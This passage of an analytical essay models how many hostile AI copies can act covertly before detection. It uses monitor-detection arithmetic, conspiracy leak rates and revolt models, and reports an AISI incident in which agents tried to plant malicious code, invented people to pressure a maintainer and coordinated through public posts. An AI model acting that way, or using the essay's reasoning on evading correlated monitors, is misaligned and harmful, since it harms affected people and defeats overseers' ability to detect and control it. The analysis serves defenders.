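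A company looking for hostile copies among its own agents has the same information problem but more freedom to act. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. If 30 of them were hostile and the company stopped agents at random, only one stop in 1,000 would hit a hostile one. But the company could also stop all 30,000. It would lose their work, but it wouldn't turn the harmless ones into enemies. A government can't do that to its population. The company loses this option once the hostile copies are running on machines it doesn't control.

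Copies may also depend on people. Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent buildings and machines for them, so the number of allies might matter more than the number of copies. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) reports a similar result for revolts. In its model, two sides fight over populated regions, and both fight better where the local people support them. Each side attacks only from regions that support it, because its forces in hostile regions are busy policing the population. The outcome doesn't depend on the initial size of either force, provided that each holds some friendly territory.

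A side wins outright if the ratio of its supporters to the enemy's is larger than the enemy's advantage in regions that support the enemy. If 60 percent of people support the government and the rest support the rebels, the government's ratio is 1.5. The government then wins if the rebels are less than 1.5 times as effective at recapturing regions that support them as the government is at taking those regions. If the rebels' advantage is larger, the government can't win. It can still avoid defeat if its own advantage in regions that support it is at least 0.67, the ratio of rebel supporters to government supporters.

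Atkinson and colleagues had no data good enough to test the model. In June 2011 they thought a long stalemate was the most likely outcome in Libya under the conditions of the time, but the rebels captured the capital that August with help from NATO air strikes. The model allows foreign help to break a stalemate, so the rebels' success doesn't refute it, but does show how hard it is to estimate the conditions. The result about starting numbers is still useful. When a force grows mainly by freeing regions where people already support it, its initial size mostly affects how long the conflict takes.

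### When extra copies give the others away

Deitchman's guerrillas lose one fighter at a time. A covert operation can lose everything when the defender finds a single member, because the discovery reveals the plan. Suppose the defender notices each copy with probability q, independently of the others. All A copies stay hidden with probability

$$(1-q)^A$$

If each of A copies does one unit of work, and the work is worth something only if no copy is noticed, the expected amount of undetected work is A(1 − q)^A, where q is each copy's chance of being noticed. As A grows, this rises at first because more copies are working, then falls because the chance that they all stay hidden shrinks faster than the work grows. For small q, it is close to Ae^(−qA), which is largest when A is 1/q. The table uses q = 0.001.

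| Copies | Chance that all stay hidden | Expected undetected work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 500 | 61% | 303 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 270 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |

An attacker with 10,000 copies can expect to achieve less than an attacker with one. An attacker with millions of copies would have to leave almost all of them out of the operation. If the defender doubles q to 0.002, the best number of copies falls to 500, and the expected work at that number also halves.

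The calculation suits operations that must stay secret to the end, such as a hidden change to software that the defender could undo if they found it, but not operations that finish before anyone can respond. It also assumes that each copy adds a fixed risk of discovery, however long it runs. If the risk comes from each hour of work instead, a thousand copies working for one hour are as likely to be discovered as one copy working for a thousand hours, so dividing the same work among more copies neither hurts nor helps secrecy.

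Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Copies of one model behave alike, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all. Suppose the monitor has a 10 percent chance of being able to detect this kind of behaviour at all. If it can, it detects each copy with probability 0.01, and otherwise it detects none. The average q is still 0.001, but the chance that all 1,000 copies stay hidden rises from 37 percent under independence to 90 percent (own derivation). The defender shouldn't count on large numbers to reveal an attack if all its monitors look for the same thing. Using monitors that work in different ways brings the result closer to the table's figures.

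Noticing a copy also helps only if someone then acts. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alarm, and the Hugging Face attack followed.

### Do copies leak less than people?

The same arithmetic applies to human conspiracies. In a 2016 paper, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated how likely a member of a conspiracy is to expose it, by accident or on purpose. He used three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes; the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men's syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million conspirators per year.

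If each of A members leaks at a constant yearly rate p, the secret lasts for t years with probability e^(−pAt). At Grimes's rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, but only about 125 could keep one for a century at the same risk. A secret shared by one million members would have about a 2 percent chance of lasting a year and a 71 percent chance of lasting a month.

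Critics object that Grimes estimated the rate from only three cases, all of which had failed. Leaving out secrets that people kept successfully makes conspiracies look more likely to leak than they are. But he also counted everyone who worked at the National Security Agency, including many who knew nothing of the programmes, which makes the estimated leak rate per person too low. Leaks also aren't independent, since one person's decision to speak may encourage or frighten others. The general pattern he found is more believable than the exact rate.

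Copies might leak less than people. They don't retire, fall out with a spouse or sell a story to a newspaper. A copy that finishes its work and stops can't reveal anything later unless it has left records. Fast copies might also finish in days a plan that would take people years, which leaves less time for a leak.

Copies leave far more records than people do. The company that runs them can store every message and action, and often the written reasoning as well. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' messages to each other, whereas few human conspirators would hand theirs over. A defender who has the weights can also start a new copy and question it thousands of times in different ways, which police can't do with a human suspect.

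Because the copies share weights, many will probably report a plan like this one if the model tends to do so, and perhaps none will if it doesn't. Nobody seems to have measured how often copies taking part in a real covert operation report it. The formula depends only on the product pAt, so for a conspiracy of a million copies to last as long as one of a thousand people, each copy must leak at a thousandth of the rate of each person.

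### AISI's runs in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has since had a small, unplanned case of copies acting covertly. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, without being told to, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

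Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the counts don't represent 19 separate decisions to break the rules. They are only a rough guide to how often another agent would behave this way.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused despite this small false consensus. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for handling such files.

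An agent can invent more supporters with almost no effort, but they help only if the reviewer relies on other people's opinions. A reviewer who reads the code can reject it however many people vouch for it. That protection depends on the reviewer having enough time and skill, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

The way AISI found out fits the assumption that one discovery can expose everyone. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one test system. Staff found the malicious code, declared an incident and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They went through the records of all 122 runs and found the rest of the actions. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so an operation that needed only three days could have finished before it was detected. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch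 the test as it ran and is now adding some.

AISI hasn't found any resulting harm. It doesn't know when the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real, and it thinks the conditions of the test partly explain the behaviour. Some incorrect instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task as intended, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

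One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. The messages made the agents more effective as a group, but anyone else could read them too.
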